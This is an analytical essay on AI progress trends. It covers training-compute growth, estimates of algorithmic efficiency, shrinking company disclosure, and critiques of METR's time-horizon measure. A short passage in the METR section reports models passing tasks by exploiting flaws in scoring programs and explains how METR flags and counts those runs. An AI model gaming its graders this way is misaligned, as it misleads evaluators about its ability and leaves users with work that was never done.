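OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled about every two years until 2012 and every 3.4 months since then. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) called this growth astoundingly fast, but it did not last. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis which found that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero. At the rate OpenAI found, it would have used several hundred times as much.

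The 3.4-month figure came from only 15 systems. The last, AlphaGo Zero, spent most of its compute on simulated games that produced its training data, which few other systems did. A large outlier at the end of a short series can make the trend look steeper.

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 milestone systems and fitted separate trends to them:

| Period and models | Number of models | Doubling time (months) | Range (months) |
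|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010, all | 19 | 21.3 | 17.0–29.3 |
| 2010–2022, regular-scale | 72 | 5.7 | 4.3–9.0 |
| September 2015–2022, large-scale | 16 | 9.9 | 7.7–17.1 |

The change around 2010 is far too large to be due to chance, unlike the faster fall in solar costs. Twelve years at the new rate multiplied compute by about 40 million, whereas the old rate would have multiplied it by about a hundred. The old trend is based on only 19 models over 58 years, but its estimated range doesn't come close to overlapping with that of the new trend. The exact date of the change is less certain, because Sevilla and colleagues found no sudden jump, and starting the new era in 2012 instead of 2010 barely changed their results.

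Epoch AI later tripled the number of estimates and found that the compute of notable models grew 4.1 times a year between 2010 and May 2024. For frontier language models, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports growth of five times a year since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020, and growth of four to five times a year from there predicts that the largest model of March 2023 would use between 1 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4 came out that month and falls within this range at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, although that figure is an outside estimate by Epoch AI.

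### Whether company money caused the break

Compute began to grow faster around 2010, four or five years before companies took the lead in notable models and about seven years before industry-only teams dominated the models with the most compute. This timing suggests that the move to companies didn't start the faster growth. The earliest entries in Epoch AI's series from 2010 come from the University of Montreal, MIT, the University of Bonn, Johns Hopkins and the University of Toronto.

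University groups could increase their compute quickly because they started with so little. According to OpenAI, machine learning researchers rarely used graphics chips before 2012, and most results from the next two years needed no more than eight. A group could move from an ordinary processor to a few graphics chips, and gain much more compute, without a company's budget.

Company budgets better explain the appearance of much larger models in late 2015. Sevilla and colleagues identified a separate group of large-scale models, beginning with DeepMind's AlphaGo, that used 10 to 100 times as much compute as other systems of the time. They presumed that large corporations could break the earlier trend because of their larger budgets. But they chose which models to include in this group by intuition and justified the choice afterwards. Among models that set a new record for compute, growth was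 equally fast before and after September 2015. Company money may therefore have caused a one-time jump in compute without speeding up its growth.

Compute growth at the frontier seems to have slowed after research moved to companies. Epoch AI found that the compute of models ranked among the ten most compute-intensive at release grew 5.3 times a year from 2010 to May 2024, but only 4.2 times a year after 2018. The size of the slowdown depends on the choice of models, and the later rate drops to 3.3 if the two largest AlphaGo systems are included. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early deep learning experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, but that once runs passed about 10^22 FLOP, developers needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to get.

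A trend can also stay steady while what sustains it changes. Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023. A developer who wants five times as much compute each year therefore has to spend about 5/1.49, or 3.4 times as much, close to the 3.5-fold yearly growth in training costs that Epoch AI reports. At 3.5-fold a year, costs rise more than 500-fold in five years. Universities could start a trend like this but could not have kept paying for it. Without companies, growth in compute would probably have fallen towards the much slower rate of hardware improvement at some point in the late 2010s.

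So Hall may have been right that money mattered, even though the slope changed earlier than his account implies. Companies seem to have prolonged a fast trend that university researchers began, and a search for a change of slope in 2015 would miss that effect. They have done this partly by training models for longer. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and expects this growth to stop around 2027 because runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense.

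### Better algorithms before deep learning

More compute is only useful if programs use it well. Katja Grace gathered evidence on this for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Her report, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), defines algorithmic progress as better performance on the same amount of hardware. The six domains are chess and Go programs, physics simulations, factoring large numbers, SAT solvers (programs that test whether a set of logical conditions can all hold), mixed integer programming (a type of planning problem), and some forms of machine learning.

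Grace found that gains from algorithms were 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware. If hardware performance doubles every two years, better algorithms alone would double performance every two to four years, or improve it by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 a year.

Better algorithms and better hardware contributed about equally to the progress of SAT solvers over two decades. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which one team ran solvers from 2019 on hardware from 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019. The two combinations solved about the same number of problems.

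Sherry and Thompson (2021) examined more than 100 families of algorithms and found little or no improvement in about half of them. Some of the others improved enormously, especially on large problems. For problems with a million items, between 30% and 43% of the families had improved faster than hardware.

A better algorithm often helps more with large problems because it slows how quickly the work grows with problem size. Suppose an old method takes n² steps to process n items and a new one takes n × log₂ n. With 1,000 items, the new method needs about 10,000 steps instead of a million, a hundredfold saving. With a million items, it needs about 20 million steps instead of a trillion, a 50,000-fold saving. The measured progress from the same invention therefore depends on the size of the problem.

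### Matching AlexNet with less compute

The best-known measurement for deep learning comes from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), which tracked how much compute later image classifiers needed to become as accurate as AlexNet. By 2019, they needed 44 times less than AlexNet had in 2012. Efficiency had doubled every 16 months, while hardware that doubles every two years would have improved elevenfold over the same period.

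Efficiency improved faster on other tasks, over shorter periods. OpenAI reports that one translation system matched an earlier one with 61 times less compute after three years, and that a Go program matched its predecessor with eight times less after one year. Both comparisons are between successful systems, so they don't show how fast efficiency improved on a typical task.

Measuring efficiency against a fixed target also leaves out anything the older system couldn't do. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown argue that new capabilities probably account for more progress than efficiency gains, and that the 44-fold efficiency gain may seriously underestimate overall progress. AlexNet's design might need an astronomical amount of compute to match the accuracy of the best classifiers of 2019, if it could match it at all.

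The series starts in 2012, so it can't show how quickly algorithms improved while universities led. One experiment compares the two phases. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network for reading handwritten digits, kept it at its original size and trained it with modern techniques. Ho and colleagues report that its error rate fell by 60%. But a single comparison across 33 years can't show when the improvement happened, and a small network is a poor guide to how much the same techniques help a large one.

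### How a regression separates algorithms from scale

Instead of training old models again, Ho and colleagues collected published test results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The tests measured how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, a collection that language researchers have used for decades. The starting point was an existing formula for a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token:

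L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, and E is the part of it that even a perfect model could not avoid. The other two terms shrink as the number of parameters (N) and the amount of training data (D) grow. The constants A, B, α and β describe how much size and data affect the loss.

Ho and colleagues then replaced N and D with "effective" amounts that grow with the year of publication:

N_eff = N · e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D · e^(b(Y − Y₀))

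where Y is the model's year and Y₀ is a reference year. A newer model thus performs as if it had more parameters and more data than it really has. The regression finds the values of a and b that best fit the test results, and these are the rates of algorithmic progress. If effective size and effective data each double every 16 months, effective compute doubles every eight, because compute is proportional to N times D.

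In a hypothetical example, a model from 2016 has a loss of 4.0. A second model from 2016, trained with ten times as much compute, has a loss of 3.6, and so does a 2018 model trained with the same compute as the first. Comparing the first model with the second isolates the effect of compute, and comparing it with the third isolates the effect of two years of better algorithms. Those two years reduced the loss as much as a tenfold increase in compute, so algorithmic efficiency doubled every 7.2 months. The regression in effect makes many such comparisons at once.

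Ho and colleagues tried around 90 versions of the formula and concluded that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. That is an efficiency gain of nearly threefold each year, and roughly 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. But they found that growth in compute had improved performance more than algorithms had.

This method needs small models from recent years and large models from early ones. If every 2018 model had used ten times as much compute as every 2016 model, the regression could attribute the improvement to either compute or better algorithms. The real data are more varied, but newer models do tend to be larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that Whitfill (2025) argued such correlations may have inflated the total about tenfold. The choice of method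 also affects estimates for images. An earlier regression by Erdil and Besiroglu found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every nine months, whereas Hernandez and Brown got 16 months from training the models.

The formula also assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute for a small model as for a large one. Ho and colleagues tested versions without this assumption, and these fitted the data almost as well. So the data could not rule out that algorithms had helped large models much more than small ones.

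### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, tried to find the individual improvements behind the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and removed or replaced one improvement at a time. They measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute.

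The savings also did not multiply as expected. Based on their separate effects, the improvements should have made the modern network 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading type of language model before transformers, but together they made it only 7.9 times as efficient. Combined improvements in text search had fallen short in much the same way. Even after including published estimates for improvements they had not tested, such as better training data, Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a hundredfold gain for small models.

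They looked for the rest at larger scales by training LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew as the models got better. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extending both trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount of compute for a notable model of 2023, gave an early version of the transformer a 352-fold advantage.

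A better balance between model size and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling after a DeepMind model, contributed a factor of 3.7 at that scale. The other improvements counted contributed a factor of 2.6. Multiplied by the gain from the transformer, these come to about 3,400. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the better balance account for 88% of this total, and the gains from both increase with compute. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, perhaps because of better data or many small improvements that nobody has tested.

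For someone training with only 10^16 FLOP, all the algorithmic progress of the period may have increased efficiency about 20-fold. Hardware that improved twofold every two years would have improved 32-fold in a decade.

If this is right, the effect of growing budgets can be mistaken for a series of new ideas. Suppose a new type of network has an advantage over the old one that doubles whenever compute rises tenfold. A university lab with a fixed budget benefits once, when it adopts the new type. A company that raises its compute tenfold every 18 months doubles the advantage every 18 months. Anyone who compares the company's models with the old type will measure exponential progress in algorithms, even if there have been no new ideas since the new type was introduced.

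Gundlach and colleagues show that how fast algorithms seem to improve depends heavily on what they are compared with. They considered a series of ever larger transformers that use mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token. The series becomes 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but shows no growth relative to ordinary transformers because it is always about twice as efficient as they are.

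This makes it harder to separate the effect of company money from the effect of better research, because some of the spending on larger models may also show up in the data as faster algorithmic progress. OpenAI lists the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the most important idea, among notable results that used modest amounts of compute. Training its model took only about 15 times as much compute as AlexNet. A well-equipped university group could have afforded that, but not the much larger runs in which the transformer's advantage became so great.

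The 352-fold figure is less certain than the general finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. The largest network in the experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model, and a small error in either slope grows with every tenfold step of the extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that LSTMs might do better at large scale if researchers spent as many years tuning them as they have spent tuning transformers.

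*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that finding but suggests another reason for it. Economists usually treat algorithmic progress as a residual, the part of an improvement that growth in compute doesn't explain. In the simplest version,

C = A · T

where C is now capability, A the quality of the algorithms and T training compute. An extreme version in which better algorithms help only those with enough compute is

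C = min(A, T) · T

With A at 100 and T at 10, the first formula gives 1,000 and the second gives 100. Raising A to 1,000 makes the first result ten times as large but leaves the second unchanged until compute grows too.

But researchers may have developed algorithms that suit large models because compute was growing so fast. In that case, slow progress at small scale would partly result from the move into industry. If budgets had stayed small, researchers might have found more ways to improve small models, so small budgets would not have prevented all the algorithmic progress that now seems to depend on scale. The experiments can't settle this, because they only cover algorithms that somebody chose to develop.

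### Why recent estimates are so far apart

Newer estimates use scores on many benchmarks instead of a single test of text prediction. One relies on the statistical model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark results into one score per AI model. It puts algorithmic progress at about 6× a year, with a range from 1× (no progress) to 50×.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher estimate, but only for catch-up progress, the rate at which compute requirements fall for a capability that some model has already reached. Aaron Scher estimated this rate separately for different levels of capability. The median was 16-fold a year, and an average that gave more weight to higher levels was about 60-fold. Scher argues that higher levels deserve more weight because they matter more and because there is little recent data on very weak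 models, which developers now seldom make or test. He forecast a rate of 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would fall between 2-fold and 200-fold.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that the result was an overestimate. One of Shah's reasons was that developers of later models were more likely to have tuned them to do well on benchmarks. Catching up should be faster than advancing the frontier in any case, because developers who are catching up know that the goal is reachable and can train on text written by a stronger model without counting the compute that went into that model.

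| Estimate | Period | What it measures | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* | Up to 2013 | Six fields of computing | 1.2–1.4× if hardware doubles every two years |
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | Matching AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7× |
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Predicting text | 2.8× (range 1.8–5.3) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Predicting text, with the compute of 2023 models | 2.1× |
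| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Predicting text, with 10^16 FLOP | About 1.3× |
| Model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index | Recent models | Many benchmarks | 6× (range 1–50) |
| MIRI | Recent models | Catching up with an earlier model | 16× (median) or 60× (weighted) |

The table appears to show algorithms improving much faster after companies took over, but the estimate for small models, about 1.3-fold a year, is within the range Grace found for the years before. Algorithms may therefore have improved at much the same pace in both periods for anyone whose compute stayed fixed, while those who kept buying more compute gained far more. The acceleration could also be real, since chess programs and language models are too different to compare easily. None of the later estimates goes back far enough to show which explanation is right.

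### What companies no longer disclose

Both ways of estimating training compute need details that companies increasingly withhold. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had used at least 10^25 FLOP. It rated only nine of the estimates as high-precision, and none of these was for a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. For eight models it gave no figure and judged only that they had probably passed the threshold.

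When Epoch AI lacked technical details about a model, it often estimated the model's compute from its benchmark scores. It plotted scores against compute for models whose compute was known, then read off the compute that matched the model's score. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and sometimes by a factor of five.

Such estimates are reasonable for judging whether a model has passed a threshold, but they can't measure algorithmic efficiency. If a company finds a way to reach a certain score with half the compute, this method will still give the original amount, so the data won't show the improvement. Epoch AI was aware of this problem and did not use the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro, because better algorithms would probably have made the estimate too high.

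Compute estimates are even scarcer for newer models. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 FLOP, and it expected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 if trends continued. In mid-2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the largest run grew fivefold a year, it would reach about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP one year after Grok 4. As of October 2026, however, the only published estimates for that year's closed frontier models appeared to be informal guesses, so outsiders can't tell whether the largest runs have kept to the trend.

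### Less training compute and a better model

Even if companies fully disclosed their training compute, it would be a less simple measure of progress than it used to be. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search. Earlier versions of GPT had each used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue that pattern, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the AI news site Transformer.

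Epoch AI's explanation depends on two stages of training: pre-training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, and post-training, in which developers refine it for particular kinds of work, such as solving problems step by step. Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New techniques then improved post-training so much that developers could get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute.

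In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that would have cost $200 million in pre-training and $2 million in post-training can be matched for $20 million and $2 million. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time and experiments than competition allowed. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

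OpenAI's total compute for research and development probably rose in 2025, since its projected spending on it went from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, but a chart of final training runs would show a decline. Epoch AI infers from media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went into experiments, which a figure for the final run leaves out. That figure may also leave out the compute of a larger model that generated some of the training text. An academic paper from 1990 probably left out failed experiments too, but if experiments now take a growing share of the total, a series of final runs will increasingly understate the compute developers use.

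Epoch AI expected the fall to be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing a GPT-6 model in September 2026 but has not published a compute figure, so nobody outside the company can check the prediction.

The same month, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presented estimates of the total compute that five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers. These totals should include the experiments that final-run figures miss. But no comparable totals exist for university laboratories in the academic phase, so these estimates can't extend the series that Sevilla and colleagues traced back to 1952.

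## METR's time horizon

Training compute measures the resources that go into a model, not what the model can do, and a benchmark score of 80% is hard to interpret without seeing the questions. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, tried to measure ability in units of time. It rates each task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. Hall could have used this measure, in hours, for his Y-axis.

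Many people besides researchers follow METR's chart of these horizons. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes Wall Street investors searching it for signs that the boom is speeding up or fading, and AI companies trying to outdo each other's scores. METR takes no money from the major AI companies, but they give it computing credits in return for help with testing.

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the work a model can do, not how long the model can work alone, since models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

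### From timed tasks to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer could score. The 66 shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person up to 30 seconds. Most of the others take between a minute and 30 hours. One, which took people 56 minutes, was to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and write a program to do it.

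METR then paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks. It recorded more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by people who completed it, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as √(1 × 4), or two hours. For 21 tasks, the researchers estimated the length themselves.

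Each model attempted each task about eight times, inside a harness that let it use tools and run code. Kwa and colleagues marked every attempt as a success or a failure and fitted a logistic curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β · (ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the slope, which determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the part in brackets is zero and p is 0.5. Fitting the curve means finding the values of h and β that best match the model's successes and failures.

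The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. For 80%, β · (ln h − ln t) has to equal ln(0.8/0.2), or ln 4, which means

t₈₀ = h / 4^(1/β)

If the slope β is 0.8, the divisor is 4^1.25, or 5.7, so a model with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of 21 minutes. Real models behave much like this. In August 2025 METR gave GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted at the time in *tdko's Shortform*. With β at 0.8, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes.

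### Two seconds to half a day

The oldest model in the series, OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. Kwa and colleagues found that the frontier horizon had doubled every 207 days since then, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the collection to 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 models. The first five rows below come from that revision.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
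|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

The figures for Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In January, Ajeya Cotra of METR had predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Opus 4.6 got halfway to that figure within weeks. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

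The intervals are wide, but the errors tend to affect all models in the same direction. If METR chose tasks that happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon would be too long. Multiplying every horizon by the same factor shifts the line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope, so Kwa and colleagues trusted the doubling time more than any single horizon.

### Whether the horizon grew faster

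The doubling time depends heavily on where the trend starts. The last column of the next table extends each trend from Opus 4.5's time horizon of 5.3 hours to 167 hours, which METR counts as a working month.

| Trend starts in | Doubling time, 170 tasks (days) | Doubling time, 228 tasks (days) | Growth per year, 228 tasks | Horizon reaches a working month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196 | 3.6× | July 2028 |
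| 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) | 6.9× | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 | 17× | February 2027 |

The growth in the time horizon since 2019 can be described as a steady exponential, but since 2024 the horizon has doubled more than twice as fast as that trend. The two periods overlap, so the 2019 figure includes some of the recent growth. Comparing individual models roughly separates the periods. The horizon doubled about every seven months from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and about every five months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5.

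That comparison depends on GPT-4's measured horizon. When METR changed its tasks, GPT-4's horizon fell by 35% and GPT-5's rose by 55%. A lower horizon for GPT-4 makes growth before it look slower and growth after it look faster. With the original tasks, the interval for the trend since 2023 includes the long-run figure of 196 days, so the apparent speed-up could be an accident of which tasks METR had picked. The interval from the new tasks excludes that figure. METR thinks the new tasks are better but probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

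Another problem with the 2024 start date is that people became interested in it after the chart seemed to bend there. A trend that starts where the points begin to climb faster will exaggerate a speed-up. METR also gives no interval for the 89-day figure.

Equal multiples of human time may not be equal increases in difficulty for AI either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed the 228 tasks and estimated from the data how difficulty for AI rises with human time. Difficulty barely rose between two and 30 minutes and rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

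Frontier models crossed this easy stretch in 2023 and 2024. GPT-4 started near the bottom of it, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, at 40 minutes. Some of the fast growth since 2023 must therefore come from the choice of unit. But in the nine months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the horizon grew more than fivefold, entirely above 30 minutes. That is a doubling time of under four months, so the easy stretch doesn't explain the whole speed-up.

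### Why the series can't test the move to companies

Even if progress did speed up in 2023 or 2024, that would be little evidence for or against Hall's prediction. By then, companies had led in producing notable models for most of a decade, and they built every model METR used for its long-run trend. A change in technique is a more plausible cause. Lee describes o1 as OpenAI's first "reasoning model". Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has since driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics.

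The series is hard to extend back into the academic phase. A speech recogniser from 1995 can transcribe a sentence but can't attempt any of METR's other tasks, so it has no horizon in METR's sense. Extrapolating the trend backwards doesn't help, because a horizon that doubled every seven months would have been about half a millisecond in 2012, and no programming task is that short.

Company ownership also makes it hard to correct earlier estimates, because outsiders can't run a better test on a model the company has withdrawn. OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 by the time Kwa and colleagues ran their tests, so they used substitutes that the company described as equivalent. In January 2026, METR re-estimated time horizons for only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available.

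### Too few long tasks

METR needs tasks a model can do and tasks it can't, because the horizon lies between them. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

Under the logistic formula with a slope of 0.8, a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds at 58% of eight-hour tasks, and a model with a 24-hour horizon succeeds at 71%. The gap is about as large for longer tasks, so across 31 tasks it comes to four extra successes. A few lucky runs or badly estimated task lengths could therefore double a model's measured horizon.

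That is why the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than 12 times the lower, and even doubling every 89 days, the time horizon would take almost 11 months to grow that much. Lee quotes a post in which METR's David Rein stressed how noisy the estimate was, and concluded that the acceleration of early 2026 might be real or a statistical artefact. Since May, METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

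On 3 March 2026, METR also corrected an error in its own regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) says the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. At a doubling time of 131 days, a 20% reduction equals six weeks of progress, which is small compared with the other uncertainties. The first five rows of the table of models predate the correction.

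Cheating is another source of uncertainty. A model can sometimes get a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work. METR uses software to flag suspicious runs and has people check them, but it then has to decide how to count the runs in which the model cheated.

More tasks wouldn't make it easier to decide how to score cheating runs. A cheating run should count as a success if the model could have done the task honestly and as a failure if it couldn't, but the run itself usually doesn't show which is true. Failure seems the better choice for estimating what a customer would get, since the work didn't get done, but it may be too harsh for judging how capable the model is.

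METR published an update with much longer tasks on 20 November 2026. Even its title, in the version by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, goes on to say that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account from MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Earlier that month METR had studied whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, and for that it relied on an index of benchmark scores, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

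### Whose working time

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus praised the care that went into the tasks but thought it was a mistake to measure their difficulty by how long people take. Some evidence supports METR's approach. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in models' average success. They also acknowledged that tasks of the same length can differ widely in difficulty for AI, which is one reason the intervals are so large.

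The human time for a task also depends on whom METR times. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the sample as very small and biased. Most of the people METR timed had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and they worked without the background knowledge that an employee has. On some jobs from METR's own software projects, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The models did as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. So a task that METR rates at two hours may take an experienced employee a few minutes.

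On the tasks longer than a minute, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, and METR averaged only the times of the successes. If slower people tend to give up, the recorded times are too short. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous re-analysis from late November, found that accounting for failures raises the horizons by 28–47%. A consistent error in the recorded times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

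However, none of the variations changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, which supports METR's confidence in the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test one possible source of error. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, it would have understated the length of those tasks more than that of the easy ones, and the horizon would have grown faster than the chart shows.

### Succeeding half the time

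Few employers would accept a worker who fails at half of all assignments, and Marcus also criticised the 50% standard. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, describe a related argument by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord found that METR's data fit a model of exponential decay, in which the chance of failing is the same for every additional minute of work. A model with a 50% horizon h then completes a task of length t with probability

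p = 2^(−t/h)

so the chance of success halves with each further stretch of length h. Setting p to 0.8 gives a task length of 0.32h, about three times shorter than the 50% horizon. Margondai and colleagues put Ord's ratio at roughly four, and Kwa and colleagues measured ratios of four to six.

The two curves differ more at the high reliability that unsupervised work requires. For a 50% horizon of two hours, Ord's curve gives a 99% horizon of a little under two minutes, while METR's curve with a slope of 0.8 gives 23 seconds. METR's data can't show which is closer to the truth at 99%.

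METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, and that a few broken ones would distort the result. It expects the 99% trend to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which had doubling times of 207 and 204 days in the original study. This is plausible because, under the formula, if β stays the same across models, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon and both double at the same speed. The choice of 50% therefore affects estimates of what a model is useful for much more than estimates of how fast models are improving. But if newer models failed less often on easy tasks without getting better at harder ones, β would rise, and the 50% horizon would not reflect that improvement.

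A model with a 50% success rate can also be much more reliable on some tasks than on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who can tell in advance which tasks the model is likely to complete will do much better than 50%. Such large differences between tasks of similar length also fit poorly with the idea that every minute of work carries the same risk of failure.

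### Cleaner than real work

The most serious objection is that METR's tasks leave out much of what makes work difficult. Witkin quotes METR's own list of how the tasks differ from real work: a program scores the results, there is nobody to negotiate or compete with, resources are rarely limited, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. Real assignments can be vague, and people may disagree about whether they were done well.

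Kwa and colleagues tested this by rating their longer tasks on 16 features of messy work, such as novelty or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on messy and clean ones. If that holds for real work, METR's horizons are too long but its doubling time is about right. But a program scored even the messiest tasks, and METR later found that models did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead.

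*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, uses OpenAI's and Google's own records to estimate how long a task AI can complete 80% of the time in actual research work. The estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's tasks were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. METR's contractors lacked background knowledge and had taken up to 18 times as long as maintainers, which could explain much of the gap. Naam also inferred the METR-style horizons from a benchmark index, because METR had not measured the models directly.

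Naam's claim about growth is more damaging, because METR's defence rests on the growth rate. He found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Assuming a slope of 0.8 for the curve relating success to task length, that rise would mean a 3.7-fold longer horizon in seven months, close to METR's recent pace. Both estimates are weak evidence, because Naam's covers only four months and the other depends on an assumed slope.

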